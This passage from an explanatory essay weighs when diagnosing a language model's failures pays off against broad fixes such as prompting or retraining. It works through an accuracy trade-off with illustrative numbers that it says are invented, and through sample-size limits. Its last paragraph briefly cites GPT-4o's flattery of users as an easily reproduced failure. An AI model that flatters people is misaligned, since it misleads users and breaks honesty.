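A broad definition of responsibility can also count a step as responsible when it is a good place to intervene but a poor explanation of the failure. With the answer in the prompt, correcting a late step might succeed by steering the model towards that answer, even if the original mistake came much earlier. CausalFlow's smaller edits are still useful to a developer who wants to see what changed or to collect pairs of wrong and corrected steps for training. Self-Refine's larger rewrites are the better choice for someone who only wants a working program.

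### When an explanation earns its cost

Rare failures and costly side effects make a precise repair more valuable. Let $e$ be the share of requests on which a model fails, $r$ the share of those failures that a repair fixes, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The net change in accuracy is

$$e\,r - (1-e)\,d$$

Suppose a model fails on one request in 1,000. A broad repair that fixes 90% of the failures but spoils 0.2% of the right answers would fix 90 answers in every 100,000 and spoil about 200. A narrow repair that fixes only half of the failures and spoils 0.01% of the right answers would fix 50 and spoil about 10. If the model failed on one request in ten, the broad repair would be far better. (These numbers are invented, and they treat all errors as equally serious.)

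In the first case, an explanation is worth the effort if it makes the repair narrower. Developers can't assume it will, given the side effects that Yang and colleagues measured, and small tests won't show whether it did. If a repair spoils none of 1,000 right answers, the true rate of spoiled answers could still be as high as 0.3%, which is more than enough to cancel the benefit of the broad repair. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000 answers.

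Explanations are also more useful when developers have little or no training data for the fix, as with SHIFT when no balanced biographies exist, or when a failure has occurred only a handful of times. By contrast, developers could produce as many examples of GPT-4o's flattery as they wanted. When examples are this easy to produce, it makes sense to try the prompt and the retraining first, and to diagnose the problem if they fail or if nobody can tell what else they have changed.
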